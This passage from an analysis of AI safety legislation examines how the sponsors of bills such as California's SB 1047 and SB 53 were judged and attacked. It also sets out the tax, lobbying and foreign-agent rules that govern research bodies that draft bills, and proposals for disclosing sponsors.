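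A combination of the first two explanations seems most likely. Officials can weigh an argument without trusting its author, but they rely on the organisation's name when they have to take a fact on trust. They may not notice a short mention of an unfamiliar group, but they do notice the logo of a well-known political opponent.

### What this means for AI bills

None of these experiments varied the organisation named on an AI proposal. Schiff and Schiff studied AI but kept the sender the same. Zelizer studied real bills, but only minor and mostly uncontroversial ones about veterans. Most participants in the other experiments were civil servants, local politicians, economists or members of the public.

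Doberstein's results probably apply best to the staff who advise on bills, such as the committee consultants who write California's bill analyses, because their work is similar to a provincial policy analyst's. A university's name may help a proposal more with these staff than with an elected member who has already taken a side.

An organisation's name should also matter more when its claims are hard to check. A legislator worried that SB 1047 would send founders to prison for honest mistakes could look up what perjury means. She could not easily check Nathan Calvin's estimate of what compliance would cost, let alone anyone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, so she would have to rely more on who was speaking. AI safety bills depend heavily on such estimates, so names may matter more for them than they did for Cruz's invented policies.

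The experiments can't show whether Newsom's panel was influential because its members were professors or because he had chosen them. Doberstein's analysts and the Spanish politicians both judged advice more favourably when it came from a university, so the academic names probably helped. But none of the researchers varied whether the official had asked for the advice. The closest evidence is that the Spanish mayors were at least as likely to act on advice from an ally as on advice from a university.

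Another difference is that the legislators in Zelizer's study heard one calm briefing on each bill, while those who voted on SB 1047 heard from both sides for months. Cruz points out that repeated or competing messages could strengthen the effect of a source cue or cancel it out.

Party loyalties may also become more important. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and a study of debates over AI laws in three of those states. It describes early AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and examines what could make it partisan. If AI policy does become partisan, more legislators will treat an organisation's name as a sign of which party it helps, and the Spanish results will become a better guide to how they judge proposals.

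For now, many legislators will not recognise the names of AI groups. The housing association that Cruz invented scored 5.0 for trust, close to the government agency's 5.2 and well above the real bank association. A new organisation may therefore start out fairly well trusted, but it could lose that trust once legislators learn who funds it.

Researchers could test much of this with Schiff and Schiff's method. They could send every state legislative office the same one-page summary of an AI bill, attributed at random to a university, an advocacy group, a company or nobody. With about 1,800 offices in each group and a response rate of around 3 percent, they could detect a difference of about two percentage points. They would learn more from counting requests for a meeting or a draft than from counting clicks, and they could follow the offices through the session to see which legislators cosponsored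 the bill.

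## How have opponents used the sponsors of AI bills against them?

Officials seem to rely more on an organisation's reputation when they can't check its claims, so attacking the organisation can be an easy way to oppose its bill. Opponents of SB 1047 and SB 53 accused the sponsors of seeking profit, serving rich donors, holding extreme beliefs or secretly acting for a company. The bills' supporters made similar accusations in return.

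### A sponsor with a company

Gorrell (2024) reported in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*, an article for the technology publication Pirate Wires, that Dan Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI safety tools. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose action fund sponsored SB 1047. The bill required developers to test their largest models and hire outside auditors. Gorrell argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market he had helped to create, and that Gray Swan could gain power over the industry if its methods became the standard. The article is dated 19 June 2024 but mentions testimony from 2 July, so Gorrell must have written or updated it later.

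Hendrycks did co-found the company while campaigning for the bill. But Gorrell went beyond the evidence in claiming that the action fund wrote the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, then the fund's senior policy counsel, had said on a podcast that the fund gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff "made the final call". Pirate Wires also corrected its statement that the state's new regulator would choose the auditors.

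Hendrycks replied that auditors would work like accountants, checking whether a company had done what it promised, not whether its tests were good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits. Gorrell answered that auditors would still need data, which a tool like Gray Swan's could supply. Gorrell's point is reasonable, since any developer covered by the bill might have bought testing tools.

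The bill's history makes it unlikely that Hendrycks designed it for Gray Swan's benefit. The Assembly's privacy committee added the audits, and testing was already in the outline Wiener published before he had any sponsors.

On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser, "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". The company took no position on the bill and said it would not become an auditing company. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, wrote that he had given away about $20 million in shares, then corrected the claim. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was equity in Elon Musk's company xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down. He told Time that he holds no xAI shares and takes a salary of $1 a year.

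Hendrycks removed his most direct financial interest in the bill by giving up his shares, but Fortune (2024) was still recounting the accusation in November, after the veto. The divestment also left the bill's text unchanged, so if the testing and audit rules were too generous to safety companies before 25 July, they remained so afterwards.

### Donors and beliefs

Other critics focused on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members think AI could cause human extinction. Pirate Wires reported that the Center for AI Safety had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely tied to the movement. Critics had already objected to the foundation funding fellows in Congress.

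*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with links to effective altruism (EA) with "EA just doing EA things". From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* accused "unscientific Doomer billionaires" of paying the salaries at the Center for AI Safety.

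The money and the beliefs were real, and they help to explain why the Center worked on a bill about mass casualties rather than, say, deepfake pornography. Supporters answered that much of the coalition had no connection with either the money or the beliefs. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous sources in the campaign, described Economic Security California Action as an ordinary progressive non-profit seeking to spread the benefits of AI. SAG-AFTRA, the Hollywood actors' union, also supported the bill, and its letter to the governor was mainly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs. A poll that supporters and opponents designed together found that Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25.

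Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, pointed out that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. Ball thought they supported the bill because they disliked AI. If so, the supporters were right that people could want the bill without fearing extinction, but the actors' support is little evidence of whether its safety rules were good. Astral Codex Ten also welcomed a sympathetic article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* as a sign of wider support, then admitted in a footnote that the article's author was an effective altruist.

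Hendrycks dismissed the other side in much the same way, telling Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". Some critics did have specific objections. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, agreed that developers should be more accountable. But he told Goldman that the bill's drafters had misunderstood who trains large models, since public bodies and groups of researchers do so as well as big companies.

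Even the article about "Doomer billionaires" made a claim that readers could check. It said the amended bill had not really abolished the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state regulator, but had renamed it the Board of Frontier Models. Readers could compare the two bodies' powers without knowing who funded the Center for AI Safety.

The donors' beliefs have some bearing on the bill's merits, because if they are wrong about the danger from AI, the bill would have prevented fewer disasters than they hoped and its costs would be harder to justify. Critics still have to show that the donors are wrong, not just name them. Parts of the bill, such as the rules on models that could help someone attack critical infrastructure, also made sense without a belief that AI could cause human extinction.

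### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy interrupted Calvin's dinner to deliver a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. By then Calvin was general counsel of Encode, which had three full-time employees and was one of the bill's sponsors. Encode received a subpoena too. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Musk, who wanted to stop it from becoming a for-profit company, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments.

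At least seven non-profits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests sent to Encode, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #15*. Several asked whether Musk or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had funded Encode or coordinated with it. Three went much further:

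- Encode had to identify all its funders, with the amount and date of each contribution.
- It had to hand over all its documents about OpenAI's governance and structure.
- It had to hand over all documents and communications about SB 53 or the bill's possible effect on OpenAI.

Another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly had to produce documents on SB 1047 and on AB 501, a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's conversion (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

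Kwon said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and had sided with Musk, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors. He called subpoenas routine in litigation and said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents, then negotiate. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to make it fit with other standards. Those comments included OpenAI's request to Newsom for exemptions.

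Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he had waited until Newsom signed the bill to say so because he didn't want the dispute to distract from the bill's merits. Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk's money. His group had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year.

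OpenAI learned little from Encode, which objected to the requests and handed over no documents. In the main lawsuit, a magistrate judge blocked further requests for evidence about Musk's offer to buy OpenAI and about Meta's role (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The judge had earlier voiced concern about how much evidence OpenAI was seeking. By October Kwon said that this stage of the case had closed, with most of OpenAI's questions to Encode unanswered.

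The dispute still caused problems for the non-profits. Encode found lawyers who would work for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston told Field that every insurer he approached had refused to cover his group's legal costs, at least one because of the dispute.

Kwon's own list supports Calvin's account of how much OpenAI demanded. Lawyers often start with broad requests, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's communications about a transparency bill for a case about its corporate structure. The list does not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, though Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

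Legislators would have had good reason to want to know if a competitor was secretly paying for Encode's campaign. But SB 53 still would not have singled out OpenAI, because its duties apply to any developer that meets its thresholds, including Musk's xAI.

### Anthropic and its competitors

That October, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for the wave of state AI bills, as Pietsch (2025) reported. Regulatory capture means that a company bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by getting rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to impose laws on the whole country, according to Fortune (2025).

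When Sacks, then Trump's AI advisor, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", the company's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Gizmodo reported Clark as saying that talking to startups had shown the company why a federal standard mattered. In August 2026, after Sacks had left the White House, Fortune (2026) reported him making the same accusation.

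Anthropic has a commercial interest in these laws, which hold its competitors to safety practices it says it already follows. It also has financial ties to some supporters of the laws, including Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who also runs a group that Anthropic funds.

But SB 53 is poorly suited to keeping startups out of the market, because its main duties apply only to the richest developers and most startups never train a model large enough for any part of the law to apply. Encode has also attacked Anthropic when their aims differed, as Calvin did over Anthropic's leaked federal bill, which a front group would be unlikely to do.

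Opponents of SB 1047 called the bill a plot by large AI companies. Astral Codex Ten replied that OpenAI, Meta and Google had all opposed it. Their opposition is good evidence against a joint plan, although a law can help one large company and hurt others.

Supporters of regulation examine their opponents' funding too. Astral Codex Ten complained that Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress had relied on Fei-Fei Li's criticism of SB 1047 without mentioning that Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm leading the opposition, had backed her startup. The firm also backed the lobbying group that fought New York's RAISE Act. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported that the technology industry had set up a $100 million super PAC, a campaign group that can raise unlimited sums.

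Most of these connections are easier to establish than the alleged link between Encode and Musk. They are a reason to check Li's claim that the bill's shutdown rule would destroy open-source AI, but they can't show that the claim was wrong. Supporters could answer the claim by citing the bill's text, since the June amendments limited the rule to copies that the developer controlled.

### How doubt can stop a bill

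An opponent can benefit from raising doubts about a sponsor without proving that it is corrupt. *Merchants of doubt* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show how a company can gain by making a policymaker only slightly less confident in a non-profit. The model is based on campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries against scientists. In 1996, for example, a newspaper article accused the climate scientist Ben Santer of altering a United Nations report to deceive policymakers, when he had only edited it in response to reviewers.

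In the model, a non-profit knows whether a problem is serious, but a policymaker doesn't. A "moderate" non-profit lobbies her only if the problem is serious, while a "radical" one lobbies either way, and she can't tell which kind it is. Passing a law takes time and effort, so she acts only if she is confident enough that the problem is serious. A company doesn't want a law, but she ignores what it says about the problem because it would always call it minor. The company therefore pays for a public investigation of the non-profit.

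Suppose the policymaker initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the non-profit is radical. The company slants the investigation so that it labels every radical group "radical", along with half of the moderate ones. The verdict will therefore be "radical" 55 percent of the time (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5). The policymaker knows about the slant, so a "radical" verdict raises her suspicion only from 10 percent to 18 percent (0.1 / 0.55), while a "moderate" verdict removes it altogether.

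Those figures are Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon's. To see why such a small change can matter, suppose also that one problem in five is serious and that she acts only if she is more than 60 percent sure. If r is the chance that the non-profit is radical, then once it has lobbied her, the chance that the problem is serious is:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8r)

With r at 10 percent, this is 71 percent, so she acts. With r at 18 percent, it is 58 percent, so she does nothing. The table shows the effect on 1,000 problems.

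| | Without the investigation | With the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problems she acts on | 200 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| Minor problems she acts on | 80 of 800 | 0 of 800 |

The policymaker is acting rationally. In the model she even benefits, because she saves the effort of passing laws that might be unnecessary, but the public is left with 110 serious problems she would otherwise have dealt with.

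The company would have to publish the verdict even when it cleared the non-profit, which few companies would do. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon therefore consider a company that instead funds a think tank employing both respected scholars and partisans. The policymaker can't ignore the think tank's objections, even though she can't tell whether they are sincere. With the numbers above, the company would do best with a think tank that had a 60 percent chance of opposing any law regardless of the facts. The policymaker would then act on only 80 of the 200 serious problems.

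In the model, a widely trusted group is the most likely to persuade a policymaker to act, which gives opponents a reason to attack it. The model also predicts that doubts about the group change her decision only when she is close to her threshold for acting. SB 1047 passed by large margins, so most legislators who voted on it were probably not close to theirs. Governor Newsom is more likely to have been close to his, though there is no evidence that doubts about the sponsors influenced his veto.

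The model fits AI less well in other ways. It assumes the non-profit knows the truth and that only its honesty is in question, but honest experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. The company in the model has no credibility of its own, whereas many legislators want to hear from AI companies. There is also no evidence that a company paid for Pirate Wires' reporting. OpenAI's subpoenas resemble the model's investigation more closely, although OpenAI planned them as part of a lawsuit and got few answers.

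### Does opposition follow the sponsor, the party or the content?

Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, only about 2 percent of those invited. The legislators ranked seven kinds of source by how important it was to listen to them about AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. Democrats ranked academics and think tanks somewhat higher overall, but the parties hardly differed on how much to listen to them about the ethics of AI or about security and competitiveness. The survey grouped academics and think tanks together, so it can't show whether legislators saw a difference between them.

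The parties also disagreed about how to oversee AI. Formal government regulation had the support of 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. The two parties agreed on some specific measures, such as requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products.

The researchers then studied four bills that became law. In Illinois, both parties helped pass a 2019 bill that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, an amendment made some employers report the race of the people they interviewed and hired, and a small group of Republicans voted against it. Because the bill and the amendment covered the same subject in the same state, the new requirement is the most likely reason for the Republican opposition.

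Colorado's two bills are harder to interpret. In 2021, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported a bill on AI in insurance pricing, while ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes. The vote followed party lines. In 2022, a bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes after six academics supported it. The academics may have helped win those votes, but the bill mainly restricted police and schools, not private companies.

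In Idaho, a group with a financial interest in a bill won support for it from both parties. The American Bail Coalition represents bail insurers, which would lose business if courts released more people without bail. It was central to drafting a 2019 bill to open up the software that courts use to decide whom to release before trial. Some opponents said the bill addressed a theoretical problem and would delay bail reform. It passed unanimously after its author dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and kept the requirement for public access to information about the software. The bill did more for defendants than its sponsor's motives might suggest, because it let them find out how the software had judged them.

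In these cases, opposition was most clearly linked to the bills' content. Party mattered because it influenced which content legislators objected to and whom they listened to. The evidence about sponsors is weakest, since nobody tested the same bill with different sponsors, and Jacobson and colleagues looked only at bills that had passed.

The two California safety bills support this conclusion only in part. SB 53 shared two sponsors with SB 1047 but was milder, and it met much less opposition. But more senators voted against SB 1047 after Wiener had softened it than before, most likely because of the campaign against the bill that summer. That campaign included both attacks on the sponsors and warnings about the bill's effect on startups and open-source software, and the vote doesn't show how much each contributed.

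### When a sponsor's identity is evidence

Rejecting a claim only because of its source is a mistake called the genetic fallacy. But the source can be good evidence about claims the reader can't check, such as Calvin's estimate of the cost of complying with SB 1047. A legislator had good reason to consider that Calvin was campaigning for the bill, just as she should consider who pays a lobbyist who gives a much higher figure.

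Readers can also use a sponsor's interests to decide which clauses to examine. The California Senate Judiciary Committee did this well with SB 813, whose sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. The committee didn't treat that as a reason to reject the bill, and the bill's author agreed to add rules on conflicts of interest.

Gorrell could have applied the same method to Gray Swan by asking whether SB 1047 favoured one kind of testing tool, or let a company sell tools to a developer and then audit that developer. If it did, the remedy was to amend the bill, regardless of what Hendrycks did with his shares.

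Share prices offer evidence about a bill's effects that doesn't depend on trusting anyone involved. Astral Codex Ten looked at them after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The day before the veto, prediction markets had put the bill's chance of becoming law at 33 percent. If investors had expected it to cut the value of AI companies by 3 percent, the veto should have raised their shares by about 1 percent more than the rest of the market. Shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. Share prices vary too much from day to day to rule out a small cost, and the figures exclude startups that weren't yet publicly traded. The result is still hard to reconcile with predictions that the bill would devastate the industry.

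## What rules govern research bodies that write bills, and do they disclose enough?

Knowing a sponsor's interests can help a legislator decide which clauses to check, but only if she knows who the sponsor is and who funds it. American laws on tax, lobbying registration and foreign agents require outside organisations to disclose some of this information, and each covers different activities.

### How much a charity may lobby

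Many research bodies are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so they pay no income tax and their donors can deduct gifts. In return, lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of what they do. "Substantial" has no official definition, according to The Conversation's *Charities are allowed to do some lobbying*. A charity that wants a clearer limit can file a form to choose a spending test under section 501(h), though churches and private foundations can't use this test.

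The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives the formula in *Measuring lobbying activity*. The yearly limit depends on how much the charity spends on its mission:

- 20 percent of the first $500,000
- 15 percent of the next $500,000
- 10 percent of the next $500,000
- 5 percent of anything above $1.5 million, until the limit reaches $1 million

A charity that spends $2 million a year on its mission can spend up to $250,000 on lobbying. No more than a quarter of that, $62,500, can go on "grassroots" lobbying, which mostly means urging the public to contact legislators, according to Political Law Briefing (2026). If the charity spent $300,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25 percent tax on the extra $50,000, or $12,500. If it overspent heavily across four years, it could lose its tax exemption.

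A charity limited to $250,000 of lobbying can draft a bill and discuss it with legislators, but it can't match an industry campaign. The American Innovators Network signed contracts worth more than that to lobby against a single bill, New York's RAISE Act. The limit also grows more slowly than a charity's spending. A charity that spends $50 million a year can use only 2 percent of it for lobbying, compared with 12.5 percent for one that spends $2 million.

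### Does drafting a bill count as lobbying?

A charity that gives a legislator a bill it has drafted and wants passed is lobbying, unless an exception applies. Under the Treasury regulation in the eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a charity lobbies directly when it contacts a legislator or legislative employee about specific legislation and expresses a view on it. "Specific legislation" includes a proposal that nobody has introduced yet.

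One exception is for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". A study that supports a bill can still qualify if it explains the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. In one of the regulation's examples, an organisation studies a pesticide, concludes that the Senate should pass a bill to ban it, and names undecided senators on the committee. The study qualifies, but it would not if it told readers to write to those senators.

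The text of a bill alone would probably not qualify, because it contains rules but not the evidence for and against them. A report that weighs several options and includes some draft clauses is more likely to qualify. Research bodies therefore have a reason to publish recommendations and let others write the statutory text.

Another exception covers technical advice that a legislature or committee requests in writing. The request must come in the name of the whole body, not one member, and every member must be able to see the answer, according to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*. The advice can include opinions if the body asked for them or they relate directly to its request. In an example from Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501h Election* (2021), a charity's director testifies for a clean air bill at a committee chair's written request, and the charity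 doesn't have to count the cost as lobbying.

Alliance for Justice, which advises non-profits on advocacy law, suggests in *The Technical Advice Exception* (2018) that a charity informally invited to testify should ask the committee for a written invitation. The same testimony can count as lobbying or not, depending on whether the committee requested it in writing. But the exception is little use to an organisation still looking for a legislator to introduce its bill, since no committee has asked for its help. It also doesn't cover a draft that one legislator requests on her own behalf.

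Some influential drafting doesn't count towards the limit even when neither exception applies. In another of the regulation's examples, an organisation writes a safety code for electrical wiring and several states later make it law. The cost of writing the code doesn't count as lobbying, because the organisation wrote it mainly for electricians to use. A research body that wrote a testing standard for AI developers could probably make the same argument. Sending an agency detailed rules for carrying out a law that has already passed doesn't count as lobbying either. California's SB 813 leaves an agency to decide how AI verifiers qualify, so a charity could propose all of those rules without using any of its lobbying allowance.

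### Who has to register as a lobbyist?

The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act applies to companies, unions and non-profits. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an organisation must register its own staff if at least one employee makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20 percent of her working time on lobbying over three months, and the organisation spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. Research counts towards the time and spending totals if staff intended it for use in lobbying when they did it.

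Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds* (2025) explains that communications about drafting or introducing a federal bill can count as lobbying contacts, but testimony, publications and state lobbying don't. The table compares these rules with the tax rules.

| What a charity does | Counts towards its 501(h) limit? | Federal lobbying contact? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a congressional aide a bill it has drafted and supports | Yes | Yes |
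| Sends a state legislator the same bill | Yes | No, but state rules may apply |
| Testifies to Congress for a bill on its own initiative | Yes | No |
| Testifies for a bill at a committee's written request | No | No |
| Publishes a full and fair study that supports a bill | No | No |
| Asks the public to write to Congress for a bill | Yes, as grassroots lobbying | No |
| Meets a senior federal official about regulations under an existing law | No | Yes |

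The 20 percent test leaves a large gap. Ten researchers who each spent a tenth of their time on one bill would together do as much work as a full-time lobbyist, but their organisation would not have to register. GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025), from Congress's audit agency, estimates that 97 percent of lobbyists who filed new registrations also filed the quarterly reports they owed. This rate is high, but it covers only people who registered.

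State rules can also fail to cover model bills. In 2012 the campaign group Common Cause complained to Minnesota's lobbying regulator that the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) should have registered there. In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order*, the Minnesota Campaign Finance and Public Disclosure Board accepted that the evidence suggested ALEC's primary purpose was passing state laws. But it concluded that work "directed at all 50 states in the abstract" was not an attempt to influence Minnesota's legislature. The board compared ALEC with think tanks, which would otherwise count as lobbyists wherever someone read their websites. By this reasoning, an organisation could publish a model AI bill for use in every state without registering in Minnesota, though it might have to register if it met legislators there.

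### Why research bodies set up action funds

A charity that wants to lobby beyond its limit can set up an action fund, usually under section 501(c)(4). The fund can lobby without limit, but its donors can't deduct their gifts. The Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047 through such a fund.

Leaked documents show why ALEC, a charity, planned a separate 501(c)(4) organisation called the Jeffersonian Project. Common Cause's *ALEC Taking Cover from Federal, State Tax Laws* quotes a memo in which ALEC's lawyer wrote that its work was not lobbying but that "the IRS could disagree". Some donors also wanted to give to a 501(c)(4). The new body could register as a lobbyist in states with broad definitions of lobbying, so that ALEC would not have to. Common Cause was not a neutral observer, because it had filed a complaint against ALEC with the IRS. ALEC has always argued that its work is educational,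 according to the Center for Public Integrity.

ALEC was to choose the whole board of its action fund, the Jeffersonian Project, and provide all the fund's staff. An action fund can therefore have a separate name but be run by the same people as its parent organisation. The separation mainly keeps tax-deductible gifts from paying for unlimited lobbying.

### Donors and foreign agents

Think tanks don't legally have to publish their donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Restoring Trust in the Think Tank Sector*. Ben Freeman, who co-wrote it, found in 2020 that nearly a quarter of the top American think tanks disclosed no donors. Others gave only broad funding ranges, such as $100,000 to $499,999. In January 2021, Congress expanded its "Truth in Testimony" rules to make witnesses report foreign grants from the previous two years. Under those rules, a think tank that sent an aide a draft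 bill but never testified would not have to disclose anything to Congress.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, organisation or individual to register and disclose the relationship. A think tank that takes foreign money counts as a foreign agent only if it also acts for the donor or at its request. The act exempts people who do only academic or scientific work. The Quincy Institute argues that many think tanks no longer fit this exemption because they employ lobbyists and draft legislation. One think tank, the Center for International Policy, registered because of its funding from Norway.

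Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department in 2024 to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) alleges that GovAI lobbied federal lawmakers and officials without registering under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024) reported that GovAI said it was aware of the request. Since GovAI is foreign, people working for it in the United States could be its agents under the act's broad definition. Whether they had to register would depend largely on whether their work was purely academic, which the act exempts. Advising lawmakers is harder to fit into that exemption than publishing papers.

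Similar demands followed in 2026. Senator Tom Cotton asked for an investigation of groups that oppose AI development and data centres, according to Fox News. A letter from the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) raised the issue of registration for groups that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls. The Quincy Institute wants clear guidance from the Justice Department, partly because vague rules let officials enforce the act selectively against political opponents. Selective enforcement is a serious risk for AI groups because a public accusation can damage a group even if it never had to register.

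### Naming sponsors in California

A Californian could not use any of these federal rules to find out who wrote a state bill. In a 2013 investigation for the Sacramento Bee, Rosenhall found that no rule required anyone to disclose a bill's outside sponsor. Legislators and lobbyists decided privately whether to reveal a group's role. Jim Gross, a lobbyist, said that sponsorship was "a term that has no legal meaning".

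SB 598, one of the bills in the investigation, covered substitutes for certain complex medicines. Its author, Senator Jerry Hill, told the newspaper he did not take sponsored bills, and according to the committee analysis, SB 598 had no sponsor. But several key paragraphs were almost identical to bills in Indiana, North Dakota and Virginia, where legislators said the drug companies Genentech and Amgen had brought them the text. Hill said he had met both companies, but that the Legislative Counsel had written his bill and it resembled the others because he wanted consistent policy. Both accounts could be true, since the state's lawyers can work from text that originally came from a company.

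Kroeger argues that California legislators follow a strong norm of naming sponsors, even controversial ones. The analysis of a bill from the 2001–02 session names the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds as its sponsor. In the late 1980s, FBI agents investigating corruption invented two companies and got a legislator to carry bills for them. The analyses of both bills name the fake companies as sponsors.

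The tobacco example is the better evidence because everyone involved knew the name would look bad, whereas the fake companies' names meant nothing to readers and nobody had a reason to hide them. Neither example shows how many sponsors went unnamed. The norm of naming sponsors may also have weakened. The share of bills with named sponsors was 39 percent in 2007–08, 27 percent in 2011–12 according to the Bee, and 15 percent in 2013–14, though differences in the journalists' methods may explain part of the fall. The outside sponsors of the main California AI safety bills have been open about their role, perhaps because they wanted the credit.

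### Should outside organisations write bills?

Supporters of the practice point first to the shortage of expertise. If Green-Lowe is right that a congressional staffer may have half an hour a year to think about AI, a congressional office that refuses outside help will write a poor bill or none. Critics can answer that legislatures chose this shortage. Congress closed its office of technology advisers in 1995, and free drafts make it easier to keep it closed. But even if Congress reopened it now, the new staff would need time to become useful, and bills on frontier AI are already before Congress.

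Supporters also see research bodies and advocacy groups as a counterweight to companies, which will lobby anyway. In Brussels, industry had most of the meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023. Critics reply that non-profits don't necessarily speak for the public. A few foundations fund many of the groups working on AI, so a legislator who hears from five organisations may be hearing the priorities of a single donor. Foundations, unlike companies, rarely make money from a bill, so they have one less reason to slant it, but a sincere donor can still be wrong about what the public needs.

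The deepest disagreement is over whether legislators or outside drafters control a bill. Critics object that voters can remove the legislator who introduces a bill but not an outsider who drafts it. Supporters answer that unelected people, including the legislature's own lawyers, have always drafted laws, and that only elected members can pass them. Wiener rewrote much of SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, regardless of what its sponsors had first proposed, and Newsom then vetoed it.

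Critics reasonably reply that the legislature's lawyers have no policy of their own to promote, and that a vote gives members little control over details they never notice. A draft sets defaults, such as who must comply and which incidents count, and these stay in the bill unless someone objects. One Pennsylvania representative put his name to 72 copied bills, often after seeing only a short memo.

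A Senate committee noticed the legal immunity for AI companies in SB 813 and got it changed, as supporters could point out. But several well-organised groups had complained about that bill. A clause that harms people with no lobbyist may not get the same attention.

This last criticism is the strongest, but it doesn't justify a ban on outside drafts. Companies and government agencies also write default text that few members examine. An organisation that couldn't send a draft could still publish a model bill or describe its clauses over the phone. A legislature would do better to make drafts easier to trace and check.

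### Naming every sponsor

Since January 2024, every bill in the Kansas House of Representatives has had to name whoever requested it. Committees introduce almost 85 percent of the legislature's proposals, so residents who wanted to know who had asked for a bill previously had to question several lawmakers or watch videos of meetings, according to Newsday (2024). For example, a bill on how Kansas sets electric rates now shows that a lobbyist for Evergy, the state's largest electricity company, requested it.

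A rule in the Kansas Legislature's *HR 6004* covers any "person, state or local agency, organization or entity" that requests a bill, but it doesn't require anyone to say who wrote the text. The Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2671* (2026), which a committee introduced to make companies check the ages of people who use companion chatbots, names only Representative McDonald as the requester. But its short title is the "Kansas CHAT act", and the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2031* describes a "CHAT Act" with a nearly identical definition of a companion chatbot. The two bills probably have a common source, which could be an outside group, another state's bill or a proposal in Congress. McDonald may have followed the rule by copying a public text without being asked to, but the requester's name doesn't show readers where the text came from.

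Naming can also encourage people to judge a bill by its label. Blaine Finch, a Kansas Republican, opposed an earlier plan to put a legislator's name on every bill, saying that "the real merit of any bill is the idea contained in it" (Koranda 2017, *Kansas House Rejects Proposal Barring Anonymous Bills*). David Adkins, a former Kansas legislator, told Newsday that lawmakers might use the new labels to decide how to vote without reading the text. That is a real drawback, but hiding the requester wouldn't make busy members read more, and it would give an advantage to lobbyists, who already know who is behind a bill.

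### Donors, drafts and staff

Compulsory donor disclosure would show legislators when several groups share a funder, or when a company is paying for a campaign against its competitors. OpenAI had to subpoena Encode to ask about this, and got no documents. A list of donors would not show what each one could control. Barrios and colleagues found that conditions on funding can matter more to readers than the amount, so a useful rule would cover both. But disclosure might put off donors to unpopular causes, and opponents could use the list to attack a sponsor without discussing its bill.

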